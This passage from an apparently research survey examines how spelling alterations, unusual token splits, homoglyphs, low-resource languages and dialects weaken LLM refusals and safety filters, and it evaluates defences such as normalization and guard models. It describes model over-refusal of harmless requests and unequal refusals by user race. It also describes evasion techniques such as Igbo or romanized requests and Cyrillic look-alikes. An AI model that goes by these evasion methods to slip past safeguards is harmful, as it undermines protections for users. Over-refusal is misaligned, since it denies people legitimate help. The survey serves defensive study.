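The researchers applied their spelling changes to harmless questions that the model wrongly tended to refuse, to test whether it had learned to recognize harm or only to refuse more. If a model has learned to recognize harm in altered text, changing the spelling should be less likely to undo its refusals of harmful requests, but its mistaken refusals should be as easy to undo as before. Fine-tuning made both kinds of refusal much harder to undo in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 3, so these models had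 become more inclined to refuse in general.

Li and colleagues say that fine-tuning closed the safety gap in these three families, but only through this general increase in refusals. The claim holds for all three when measured by the first word of the reply, but only for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 when measured by harmful answers. Mistral's attack success fell by only 4.5 points, which could easily be noise, since three automatic judges differed by up to 18 points on the same set of answers.

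They conclude that the missing training data are necessary for a repair but not sufficient. The claim that they are not sufficient is well supported for their training method, but the claim that they are necessary is doubtful. One version of Llama 3.1 got the same refusal fine-tuning with standard spelling only. Its refusals became almost as hard to undo as those of the version trained on altered text, and it refused 67.6% of the harmless questions. So most of the effect on Llama came from extra refusal training, whatever the spelling.

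Qwen 3 came closest to a selective repair, as its refusals of harmful requests became somewhat more robust while its mistaken refusals did not. However, its attack success rate barely changed, and its over-refusal rate still rose by more than five points.

The kind of answer used in training also matters. In an early trial, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on the preferred answers from a public preference dataset, and the models then refused only 8% to 17% of harmful requests. The preferred answer is often just the less harmful of two, and may still help with part of the request.

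#### A classifier with the same tokenizer

Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, did better than any of the retrained models. Used as a filter on incoming requests, it cut attack success from 37% to 10% for Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 7% for Mistral, and raised over-refusal by less than one percentage point for each. It flagged about 95% of the roughly 40,000 altered requests.

Meta built Llama Guard 3 by further training Llama 3.1 (8B), so the two share a tokenizer and receive the same fragments. The guard flagged most of these requests as harmful, while the chat model often answered them. The pretrained model must therefore hold enough information about broken-up words for the right training to use. This agrees with the Hinglish experiment, in which Aswal and Jaiswal cut attack success by more than half without changing the tokenizer. A classifier's job is also easier than a chat model's,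 since it only has to choose a label and doesn't become less helpful by flagging strange text. Larger changes to the chat models than LoRA allowed might have worked too, but Li and colleagues did not try them.

### Unusual splits of ordinary text

Altering the spelling changes both the text and its tokens. Researchers can separate the two by leaving the text alone and changing only the split. The small tokenizer's vocabulary allows four ways of writing "cook":

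- cook
- c, ook
- c, oo, k
- c, o, o, k

All four splits decode to the same text, but only the first is canonical. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three open chat models 20 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning with the questions split in unusual ways. One version used a random split finer than the canonical one, and another used single characters. They report the share of its normal score that each model kept:

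retention = score with the unusual split ÷ score with the canonical split.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models had trained only on canonical splits, so these scores are surprisingly high. Some of the losses behind the averages were large, though. OLMo 2 dropped from 85.4% to 36.4% on a set of easy science questions when the text was split into single characters. Scores generally fell as the splits became finer, and the model that did best on the original questions also kept the most accuracy.

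An unusual split can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 normally splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

They then tested how a model processes such input. Llama 3.1 could repeat a word from an unusual split more than 90% of the time, before and after instruction training. But when shown a real misspelling and a correctly spelled word in an unusual split, it identified the misspelling about as often as chance (48% for the base model and 56% for the chat model). The model apparently treats an unusual split as a misspelling. If so, the two may pose much the same problem for safety training.

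The two studies found different results on how well models read broken-up words. Llama 3.1 recognized 92% of the words in Zheng and colleagues' test and 45% in Li and colleagues' test. The figures aren't directly comparable because the tests used different words and questions, but a likely reason for the gap is that altering a word's spelling removes information that is kept when the correct spelling is split into smaller pieces. Models may have less trouble understanding words in small pieces than words with missing or misleading letters.

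Base models understood the split words but couldn't answer properly. When asked for a recipe, one produced "I aam glade tio hear", as if it were continuing a badly spelled document. Models learned to answer fluently during instruction training, even though that training contained no unusual splits. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the chat format, which separates the user's turn from the model's, so the model does not have to imitate the user's apparent mistakes.

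This is a problem for any simple version of the mismatch hypothesis, because a behaviour learned on canonical text, answering helpfully, carried over to forms that the training never included. Refusal might carry over less well because it depends on recognizing particular content, whereas almost any question calls for an answer. The study measured only harmless tasks, so it did not test this explanation.

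Other researchers have found that models can also give unsafe answers to text that reaches them in unusual splits.

#### Tokenizing again on the server

A company that runs its own model has a simple defence against non-canonical splits. It can accept only text, and do all the tokenizing itself. If its programming interface lets customers send token numbers, the server can convert them to text and back before the model sees them:

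tokens for the model = encode(decode(tokens received)).

Since "c, ook" and "c, o, o, k" both decode to "cook", the server turns both into the single token "cook". This takes very little computation compared with running the model. A company that wants a special split, such as grouping digits from the right, can apply it afterward.

The defence doesn't work for open models, because anyone who downloads one controls the software around it and can skip the step. A developer can protect such a model only through training, and anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away.

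Tokenizing again does not help with rare scripts or changed spellings. The canonical tokenization of "cooook" is already "c, oo, ook", so converting it to text and back gives the same tokens. Correcting the text before tokenizing can help in some cases. Li and colleagues reversed the alterations by rule, which restored 60% to 100% of refusals for some kinds of alteration and almost none for another. Unicode normalization similarly replaces certain variant characters with standard ones. Neither method suits Hinglish or Arabizi, where the "altered" spelling is how people write.

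### Is the script to blame?

If splitting weakens refusals, languages whose scripts take more bytes might show larger safety gaps. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this in models that can fetch web pages.

They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help fulfill it. A model could call a tool to fetch the page or decline. Their *admission rate* is the share of requests for which a model called the tool. The model can still refuse after reading the page, so a call does not mean it gave a harmful answer. The requests were in English and six other languages, while the page, system instructions and tool description stayed in English.

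Averaged over the models, the admission rate was 46.9% for English requests and 67.4% for the other languages. Four commercial models, all released in 2025, admitted about 95% of harmless requests to summarize the same pages in both English and Igbo, a language of Nigeria, but they admitted 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. These models were therefore much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo, rather than simply calling the tool more often for any foreign text.

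Once they had fetched the page, the commercial models also gave harmful answers more often: 46.5% of the time for English requests, 67.2% for Chinese and Hindi, and 60.7% for the other four languages. The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, gave fewer harmful answers in the less supported languages, largely because they did not understand the requests. When asked to summarize requests in Igbo, they identified the goal 10% of the time.

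The change in admission rate does not follow the script:

| Request language | Script | Bytes per basic letter | Web text, billions of tokens | Admission rate compared with English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | Chinese | 3 | 39 | +7.0 points |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 3 | 24 | +11.0 |
| Swahili | Latin | 1 | 1.0 | +18.9 |
| Haitian Creole | Latin | 1 | 0.2 | +30.2 |
| Lao | Lao | 3 | 0.1 | +28.3 |
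| Igbo | Latin | 1 | 0.09 | +27.5 |

The web-text column shows how much of each language is in mC4, a public collection of web pages that researchers use for pretraining. English has 2,733 billion tokens.

Nawal and colleagues found a correlation of −0.16 between bytes per character and admission across the seven languages, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Igbo averages only 1.14 bytes per character, close to English, but has one of the largest increases, while Hindi needs more than twice as many bytes and has one of the smallest. The amount of web text is a much better predictor, and the three languages with the least all had increases of more than 27 points.

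The test is weak because it covers only seven languages. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.8 to +0.7 for the correlation, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The individual cases are more persuasive than the coefficient. Haitian Creole and Lao have similar amounts of web text and similar increases, although Lao needs about three times as many bytes per letter.

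Bytes per character is also the wrong measure for testing whether word splitting is the cause. An Igbo word has few bytes, but a tokenizer that has seen little Igbo will still cut it into several pieces. The amount of web text in a language probably predicts tokens per word quite well, and it also predicts how well a model understands the language and how much of it the safety data are likely to contain. Nawal and colleagues' result rules out encoding size as the main cause, but they don't report tokens per word, so word splitting remains a possibility.

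### The same language in Latin letters

A second control changed the script and kept the language. Nawal and colleagues converted the Hindi requests to ITRANS, a scheme that represents Devanagari with ordinary keyboard letters, and the Chinese ones to Pinyin, the standard romanization of Mandarin. They sent both to the four commercial models. All figures are admission rates in percent:

| Model | Hindi script | Hindi, romanized | Chinese script | Chinese, romanized |
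| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7 | 67.2 | 23.6 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1 | 76.3 | 44.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.9 | 88.5 | 64.2 | 91.5 |
| Average | 43.4 | 69.7 | 43.9 | 74.4 |

The romanized requests took far fewer bytes per character than those in the original scripts, and every model called the tool for more of them. Nawal and colleagues conclude that removing the original scripts left the gap intact, but the gap grew. The tool-call rate was 39.1% for English requests, about 4 points higher for requests in Hindi script, and about 31 points higher for romanized Hindi.

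The result is evidence against bytes as the cause, but it doesn't establish what the cause is. ITRANS marks long vowels with capital letters, so the dinner question would begin "Aja rAta ke khAne". Few people type this way, and a tokenizer would probably break it into more pieces than the Hindi original or the usual chat spelling. Pinyin loses information because different Chinese words often share a spelling. The models may have understood the romanized requests less well, and a model that can't identify a request's purpose may fetch the page for more information. The researchers checked comprehension of the translated requests but do not report it for the romanized ones.

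Poor comprehension can't fully explain the commercial models' behaviour. They identified the goal of 94.7% of the Lao requests, but their admission rate was well above that for English. Comprehension may explain more of Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour, since it identified only 57% of the goals in Igbo and its admission rate rose from 21% in English to 77% in Igbo.

Some of the gap has nothing to do with written form. When the four commercial models received the requests machine-translated back into English, their average admission rate was still 50.0% for those that had been in Igbo. Translation into Igbo and back had probably softened or blurred the wording of some requests. About two thirds of the Igbo increase disappeared, however, and that part does come from the language in which the models read the requests. The rates for Chinese and Hindi hardly changed. Those two increases were small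 to begin with, and tokenization can't have caused them, because they remained when the requests were in plain English.

In both studies the models had the most trouble with unfamiliar text, and fragmentation is one sign that text is unfamiliar. A better tokenizer could give Igbo words whole tokens, which would make the model cheaper to run in Igbo and might help it understand the language. The model would still have to learn which Igbo requests to refuse, either from examples or by generalizing from other languages.

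## Look-alike characters and mixed scripts

Romanizing or misspelling a word changes how it looks, but a writer can also change a word's tokens without changing its appearance, because some characters in different scripts have the same shape. For example, most fonts draw the Latin letter a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) identically. Such characters are called *homoglyphs*. Unicode calls them *confusables*, a term it also uses for whole strings that look alike.

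### A swapped letter, a swapped word and ordinary mixed text

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), the standard for detecting such text, uses the word "Circle" as an example. All of these versions look like "Circle" or very close to it:

| Version | What changed | Unicode's term | Bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | Nothing | | 6 |
| Circ1e | The digit 1 replaces l | Single-script confusable | 6 |
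| C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | Five letters come from a set meant for mathematics | Single-script confusable | 21 |
| Сirсlе | Three letters are Cyrillic | Mixed-script confusable | 9 |
| СігсӀе | All six letters are Cyrillic | Whole-script confusable | 12 |

Ordinary multilingual text can mix scripts without using look-alike characters. In "आज dinner में क्या बनाऊँ?", each word is written entirely in Devanagari or Latin, and no reader would mistake one script for the other.

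Look-alike characters are hard to detect when they make up a whole word. The Russian word сор ("litter") looks exactly like the English word "cop", and since both are real words, only the surrounding text can show whether someone has disguised one as the other.

A tokenizer processes the bytes that encode a character, not the character's shape. The small tokenizer from the first section turns "cook" into one token. If the first o is Cyrillic, the merge of o + o no longer applies, and the tokenizer produces five tokens: c, two single bytes, o and k. Those tokens rarely occur together in ordinary English, so what a classifier learned about "cook" from such text may not carry over.

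### Four ways to normalize

Unicode can often encode the same text in more than one way. For example, the letter é can be one code point, or an e followed by a separate accent. *Normalization* converts such variants to one form so software can compare them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms, which depend on two kinds of equivalence. Characters are *canonically equivalent* if they should always look and behave the same, like the two versions of é. They are *compatibility equivalent* if they stand for the same character but may look different, like the single character ﬁ and the letters f and i.

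All four forms first split combined characters into their parts and sort the accents into a fixed order. The forms with a K also replace compatibility variants, and those ending in C recombine the accents at the end. The word "ﬁancé", typed with the single character ﬁ, comes out differently in each:

| Form | Replaces compatibility variants? | Recombines accents? | Result | Code points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
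| NFD | No | No | ﬁ, a, n, c, e, accent | 6 |
| NFC | No | Yes | ﬁ, a, n, c, é | 5 |
| NFKD | Yes | No | f, i, a, n, c, e, accent | 7 |
| NFKC | Yes | Yes | f, i, a, n, c, é | 6 |

All four Unicode normalization forms (NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD) leave plain "Circle" unchanged. NFKC and NFKD also convert Ｃｉｒｃｌｅ to "Circle". This version uses full-width letters, which East Asian software uses to line up Latin text with its square characters. The same two forms convert the version written in mathematical letters to "Circle".

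No Unicode normalization form converts a Cyrillic а to a Latin a. Unicode treats them as different letters, and software has to as well. For example, the Cyrillic capital В looks like a Latin B, but its lowercase form is в. If a program merged the two capitals, it could not determine which lowercase letter to use.

### Comparing skeletons

For look-alikes from different alphabets, the Unicode Consortium publishes a table that maps each listed character to a *prototype*, a character or short sequence that stands for its shape. To check whether two strings look alike, a program reduces each of them to a *skeleton*:

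1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

(If the text contains a right-to-left script, the program first puts the characters in the order in which a screen shows them.) Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal:

skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

Steps 1 and 2 don't change "Сirсlе". Step 3 replaces the Cyrillic С, с and е with Latin C, c and e and keeps the Latin i, r and l, which gives "Circle". The skeleton of the genuine word is also "Circle", so the two are confusable.

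Unicode's table of look-alike characters, confusables.txt, has about 6,565 entries, according to a developer's blog post (paultendo, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*), but it is incomplete. Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, found that it underrepresented Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. They trained a neural network on images of characters, which predicted 8,452 look-alikes missing from the table. They inspected only a random sample of these and judged that some were probably genuine, so the number of real omissions could be much lower.

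The table also differs from a content filter in purpose, since it protects people from being fooled, for instance by a fake web address. In the previous version of the standard, the Unicode Consortium said it did not currently aim to collect data on strings that deceive automatic gatekeepers. The 2026 version drops that sentence, but the consortium still selects entries by comparing how characters look in common fonts.

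### Detecting mixed scripts

Mixed-script detection needs no list of look-alikes. Unicode records which scripts use each character, and a program takes the scripts that all the characters in a string have in common:

resolved script set = S(c₁) ∩ S(c₂) ∩ … ∩ S(cₙ)

A string is mixed-script if its characters have no script in common. "Сirсlе" is mixed-script because it contains both Cyrillic and Latin letters. "СігсӀе" passes because all its letters are Cyrillic. Digits, punctuation and mathematical letters count as belonging to every script, so "Circ1e" and "C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾" pass too.

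Some languages normally combine scripts, and the rules make exceptions for them. The entry for Japanese covers all three of its scripts. The 2026 version adds an entry for Traditional Chinese with Latin letters, so the Chinese word T恤 ("T-shirt") now counts as single-script instead of mixed. The Japanese equivalent, Tシャツ, still counts as mixed.

The three defences catch different versions of the word:

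| Version | NFKC restores "Circle"? | Skeleton matches "Circle"? | Flagged as mixed-script? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circ1e | No | Yes | No |
| C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Сirсlе | No | Yes | Yes |
| СігсӀе | No | Yes | No |

Skeletons work best here only because the program already has "Circle" to compare against. This kind of comparison works for protecting a brand name or checking words against a block list, but a classifier that reads whole messages has no such list. A developer could replace every message with its skeleton instead, but the Unicode Consortium explicitly warns against using skeletons as a form of normalization.

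### Damage to legitimate text

All of these rules can change or flag text that nobody has disguised.

The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because they remove distinctions that can carry meaning. NFKC changes 10⁵ to 105. It also changes ¼ to 1⁄4, so "1¼ cups" in a recipe becomes "11⁄4 cups".

Skeletons do more damage. Since the prototype of the digit 1 is the letter l, "Call 911" becomes "Call 9ll". The Russian word for litter becomes "cop". Step 2 removes an invisible character that Persian spelling needs, which turns the word for "a letter" (as in mail) into "names of". The two methods can also give conflicting results. NFKC converts the long s of old English printing, as in "Congreſs", to an ordinary s, while the confusables table maps it to f, which it resembles.

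Mixed-script detection affects Russian speakers in particular. A check on the whole message would flag "Новый iPhone" ("new iPhone") because it contains two scripts. A check on each word would pass it, but would flag words like SMS-ка ("text message"), in which Russians add a Cyrillic ending to a Latin word. The Unicode standard grades strings by how freely they mix scripts, and its "moderately restrictive" level allows Latin letters plus one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek. A Hindi–English username passes at that level but a Russian–English one does not. The exception makes sense for usernames and web addresses, which the levels were designed for, because Cyrillic and Greek share so many letter shapes with Latin, but it makes much less sense for conversation.

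The letter Ӏ in "СігсӀе" is used in Chechen and several other languages of the Caucasus. Many keyboards lack it, so people often type a Latin I or the digit 1 instead. A mixed-script check would flag a Chechen word with a Latin I, even if the writer's keyboard lacked the correct letter.

Linguists who build collections of texts face the same choice between matching variants and preserving what people wrote. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) examined 6,163 Instagram posts by 13 fashion brands, about 200,000 words and symbols. Of these, 899 were homoglyphs. Twelve of the brands used at least one, but Forever21 accounted for 765. The count includes stylized letters and other variants that NFKC changes, but not look-alikes such as the Cyrillic а. These were marketing posts, so a filter that treated decorative letters as a sign of evasion would have flagged many harmless messages.

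Leaving text unnormalized also caused errors. Two popular analysis programs counted the brand name Chloé as two different words, one with 256 occurrences and one with 11, because some posts encoded the é as two code points. NFC alone would have fixed this, since the two versions are canonically equivalent. Di Cristofaro chose NFKC so that stylized words would also match plain ones, though he acknowledged that it can destroy information. To limit the loss, he stored the original spelling beside each normalized word and converted emoji to text labels before normalizing, so that ™ would not become the letters TM.

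His results also show that the order of the steps matters. A third program appeared to normalize words only after splitting the text, so it still counted some stylized words separately. A filter that normalizes after tokenization would have the same problem.

### The effect on classifiers

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, measured how much look-alikes affect a classifier that labels English text as written by a person or a machine. The classifier caught every machine-written text in the test, but about four in ten got past it when they replaced a modest share of the letters with look-alikes. NFKC made no difference, as expected from the Unicode rules. Mapping common look-alikes to Latin letters before tokenization cut the share that got through to 2%.

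They attribute the failure to rare or unknown tokens. Rare tokens are the more likely cause, because this classifier is based on RoBERTa, whose tokenizer starts from bytes and so rarely needs an "unknown" token.

The 2% is probably optimistic because Creanga and Dinu chose both the substitutions and the table that reversed them. A writer who used characters missing from the table would presumably succeed more often. Elsewhere, their paper gives the original success rate as 30% instead of 41%, so the size of the effect is uncertain too. The classifier was also poor to begin with, labelling 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written at its normal setting. A detector of machine-written text may depend on patterns across a whole document, whereas a guard model may depend more on a few words.

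The same substitutions also affected a program that extracts verbs from text. With heavy substitution, it reported an error in only about 5% of cases, but most of the verbs it returned had changed. A filter built on such a program could therefore fail without anyone noticing.

### Normalize first, or train on altered text?

A developer can convert look-alike characters to standard letters before classification, or train the classifier on text that contains them. Creanga and Dinu tested only the first approach. Li and colleagues tried both on altered spellings in chat models, and neither worked reliably. Their results can't be used to rank the two approaches because the tests used different measures.

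Rules suit look-alikes because there is usually a right answer. A Cyrillic с in an otherwise Latin word almost certainly stands for a c, and a program can correct it without retraining any model. Training may still help with look-alikes missing from the correction table, since the guard model that Li and colleagues tested handled altered spellings well even when they weren't corrected first.

Filters damage legitimate text mostly by applying rules too widely. A more careful filter would convert everything to NFC, which is safe for nearly all text, and then map look-alikes only within words that mix scripts. "Сirсlе" would become "Circle", while сор and iPhone would stay as they are. The filter could classify both the original and the corrected copy but pass only the original to the main model, so a wrong correction would never change what the user asked.

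A filter that looks only for words mixing scripts would still miss words written entirely in another script. It could also check whether any language uses all the letters in a word. In "СігсӀе", which resembles "Circle", the і is used in Ukrainian and the Ӏ in Chechen, but few languages, if any, use both. The Unicode Consortium lists a check of this kind as optional. It wouldn't catch "сор", which resembles "cop" but is an ordinary Russian word. However, a single Cyrillic word in an English sentence is unusual enough to justify classifying the sentence a second time with the Latin spelling.

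## Dialects, creoles and regional varieties

Text written in ordinary letters and mostly ordinary words can still differ from the standard text in safety data. A *dialect* is a variety of a language that people in a region or social group share, with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. African American English, which many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, is one example. Researchers also call it African American Language or African American Vernacular English. A *regional variety* is a dialect tied to a place, such as Egyptian Arabic or Bavarian.

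A *creole* develops from a *pidgin*, a simplified language that adults develop when they have no language in common. The pidgin becomes a creole when their children grow up speaking it as their main language. Nigerian Pidgin is now a creole despite its name, with 100 million speakers according to *On Language Models for Creoles* (2021). Other creoles include Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, with 3.5 million speakers, and Jamaican Creole, or Patois.

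Each of these varieties has grammatical rules that standard English lacks:

| Variety | Sentence | Standard English | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African American English | She be cooking rice | She often cooks rice | "be" marks a habit |
| Singlish | She cook rice already | She has cooked the rice | "already" marks a finished action |
| Jamaican Creole | She a cook rice | She is cooking rice | "a" marks an action in progress |
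| Nigerian Pidgin | She dey cook rice | She is cooking rice | "dey" marks an action in progress |

Hinglish mixes Hindi and English, but Nigerian Pidgin is a single language, even though most of its words come from English. The distinction can be hard to apply because speakers often mix a creole with the standard language.

Dialect sentences such as "She be cooking rice" help test whether safety gaps arise because tokenizers split text into fragments. They use Latin script, and nearly all their words are common English ones, which most tokenizers can encode as single tokens. If fragmentation alone caused the gaps, models and filters should treat these sentences almost exactly like their standard English versions. The test is imperfect because some writers spell by ear (Jamaican *likkle* for "little") and dialects differ in how efficiently they tokenize. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that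 tokenizers handle African American, Appalachian and Chicano English (a variety common among Mexican Americans) less efficiently than standard American English, and Indian and Singaporean English more efficiently. The ranking was nearly the same across tokenizers.

### Missed harm and false alarms

A filter may miss harm in a dialect that it would catch in standard English, or it may flag harmless messages because of their wording. Researchers have known about the false alarms for longer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2019 in which toxicity labels and classifiers were more likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive. Outsiders may hear a community's ordinary speech as rude, and a classifier trained on their labels learns to associate the dialect with offensiveness.

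Similar problems occur with *reclaimed slurs*, insults that the targeted group has adopted for itself. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight current systems on such words and found that explicit definitions changed how a model justified its decisions more than they changed the decisions. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found both errors at once in commercial moderation services, as did *AfriGuard* (2026) in guard models for African languages.

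Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, measured both errors with one set of prompts. They took 2,216 harmful prompts for image generators and 2,400 harmless ones based on photo captions, all in standard American English, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five varieties. They ran every version through three text filters: NSFW-T, an open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. The first row of the table gives the percentage of standard English prompts that each filter flagged, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

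| Variety | NSFW-T, harmful | NSFW-T, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | OpenAI, harmful | OpenAI, harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American English | 71.6 | 15.6 | 37.3 | 3.8 | 30.0 | 0.2 |
| African American English | +16.5 | +16.8 | +15.1 | +4.3 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| Chicano English | +4.5 | +28.2 | +7.9 | −1.0 | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| Singlish | +2.4 | +5.7 | +4.7 | +4.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
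| Indian English | −2.2 | +0.1 | −2.7 | −2.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Jamaican | +1.6 | −7.5 | +4.4 | +2.7 | −4.6 | 0.0 |

NSFW-T raised the most false alarms. It flagged 44% of the harmless prompts in Chicano English, compared with 16% in standard English. In African American English, it flagged about 17 percentage points more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts than in standard English, so it was no better at telling them apart. One harmless request, for a photo of an unmade bed with an open laptop, scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English, above the flagging threshold of 0.5.

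LatentGuard's false-alarm rate roughly doubled for African American English and Singlish. Kim and colleagues describe the filter as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, but it ought to flag those.

OpenAI's service, by contrast, almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any variety, but it missed most of the harmful ones, even in the standard languages. It caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English and 25.4% in Jamaican. Its detection rate also fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. These gaps are small compared with the share of harmful prompts it missed in the standard languages.

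Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022, produced about equally harmful images whichever variety of English the prompt was in. But PromptGuard, a safeguard that works on the generator's text input, seemed to spoil 40% to 50% of the harmless images in every dialect, including Indian English, compared with 20% in standard English. This measure is crude because it counts any image that matches the request much less well once the safeguard is on, which poor image quality could also cause.

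### Dialect or just unusual text?

Filters might react to any unfamiliar text, whether or not it is a dialect. To check, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until each one was about as far from the original as its dialect version was. They measured distance with CLIP, a model that turns text into numerical representations. The effect of dialect itself is then

bias gap = change caused by dialect − change caused by typos.

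Typos changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate by less than half a point, so they explain almost none of its 28-point increase for Chicano English. Typos also break words into pieces, so this is good evidence that fragmentation didn't cause the false alarms. It would be stronger if the researchers had matched the number of tokens as well as the distance. The result is less clear for OpenAI's service. Typos matched to the Jamaican prompts lowered its detection rate by 2.8 points, compared with a total loss of 4.6, and typos matched to African American English lowered it by 1.2 points, compared with 3.1. Some of the harm it missed in dialect would probably have gone undetected in any badly spelled text.

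How efficiently a variety tokenizes partly predicts how often NSFW-T flags it. African American and Chicano English tokenize inefficiently and were flagged most often, while Indian English tokenizes efficiently and did not change the flag rate. But Jamaican prompts contain many respelled words, and NSFW-T flagged the harmless ones only half as often as harmless prompts in standard English.

Kim and colleagues conclude from the Indian English results that filters penalize the features of marginalized dialects, not unfamiliar grammar in general. The harmful prompts are weak support for this because GPT-5.4 probably changed them very little (their similarity to the originals was 0.97 out of 1). The harmless prompts changed more (0.75), and NSFW-T still did not react to them.

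The researchers also trained new classifiers with the same architecture as NSFW-T. Accuracy on the worst-served group of prompts averaged 68% when the training data contained only standard English, and 99.5% when 1% of the data, about 40 prompts, was in dialect. This improvement required no change to the tokenizer, which suggests that the gap came from missing training data. The real problem is probably harder than this test, though, because GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, so the classifiers may have learned to tell the collections apart.

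### Fewer refusals in dialect

A chat model might refuse requests in dialect less often if its safety training covers mostly standard English. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, report such an effect and call it a "dialect jailbreak". They gave two open models, Gemma 3 (12B) and Qwen3-VL (8B), 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions the instruction opened with a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others it was written in African American English or Singlish, with no biography. The Wikipedia text stayed in standard English.

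Qwen never refused. For Gemma, the researchers report that dialect cut the probability of refusal to near zero, but their comparison is with the prompts that contained a biography. An appendix also gives results for a standard English instruction without one, based on 2,201 answers for each version:

| Instruction | Counted as refusals | Share | Refusals on policy grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
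| Standard English, no biography | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
| African American English, no biography | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish, no biography | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Standard English, "White" | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| Standard English, "Singaporean" | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |
| Standard English, "Black" | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |

Gemma refused slightly more often in African American English than in plain standard English, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Adding a biography raised refusals sharply, even for a white user. This is hard to see in the statistical analysis. Its main estimate for "dialect" is a coefficient of −4.17, which means that the odds of refusal fall to e^(−4.17), or about 1.5%, of their former value. But the analysis uses the white profile as its reference, so this number compares standard English without a biography to standard English with the "White" one, and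 neither involves dialect.

Singlish lowered the refusal rate from 4.5% to 0.8%, but these were probably not refusals in the usual sense. Nearly 98% of the answers that the researchers counted as refusals asked for clarification, for example by requesting the full prompt. That is a reasonable reply to a fragment like "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical". Only 38 of the 13,206 answers refused on policy grounds, and the fragments were harmless. The Singlish instruction may simply have made the task clearer.

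The study is better evidence of unequal treatment by race. Gemma asked a "Black" user for clarification much more often than a "White" user with the same task. Chatbots that remember personal details could repeat this in every conversation. Haq and Saldías also found that answers to dialect prompts described people slightly more negatively than answers to plain standard English, by 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish on a scale from 0 to 1. These differences are too small to show that safeguards failed.

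Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, found that simply translating harmful requests into Cantonese, Shanghainese or classical Chinese left attack success at 8% or below on two models.

### Reward models and African American English

Some dialect bias may enter during safety training through the *reward model*, a second model whose scores guide some preference training. Errors in its scores can become errors in the chatbot's behaviour.

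Mire and colleagues tested 17 openly available reward models on 1,843 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse answer. They converted prompts and answers into African American English with a set of rules for grammar and phonetic spelling. A reward model got an item right if

score(better answer) > score(worse answer).

All 17 models did worse on text converted to African American English, by 1 to 7 percentage points, averaging 4. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some of the mistakes concerned safety, favoring either unsafe answers or unnecessary refusals. For a prompt requesting a partner's phone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in standard English but an answer containing a PIN higher in African American English. For a prompt asking where to have a sick dog put down, another model scored supportive advice higher in standard English but a bare refusal higher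 in African American English.

A chatbot trained on such scores would be rewarded for the wrong answer only if its training prompts included the dialect, and they rarely do. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in public preference data, and Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining collections. The larger effect on safety is therefore probably that the chatbot gets almost no practice in refusing or helping in this dialect. Companies' private reward models may also behave differently from these public ones.

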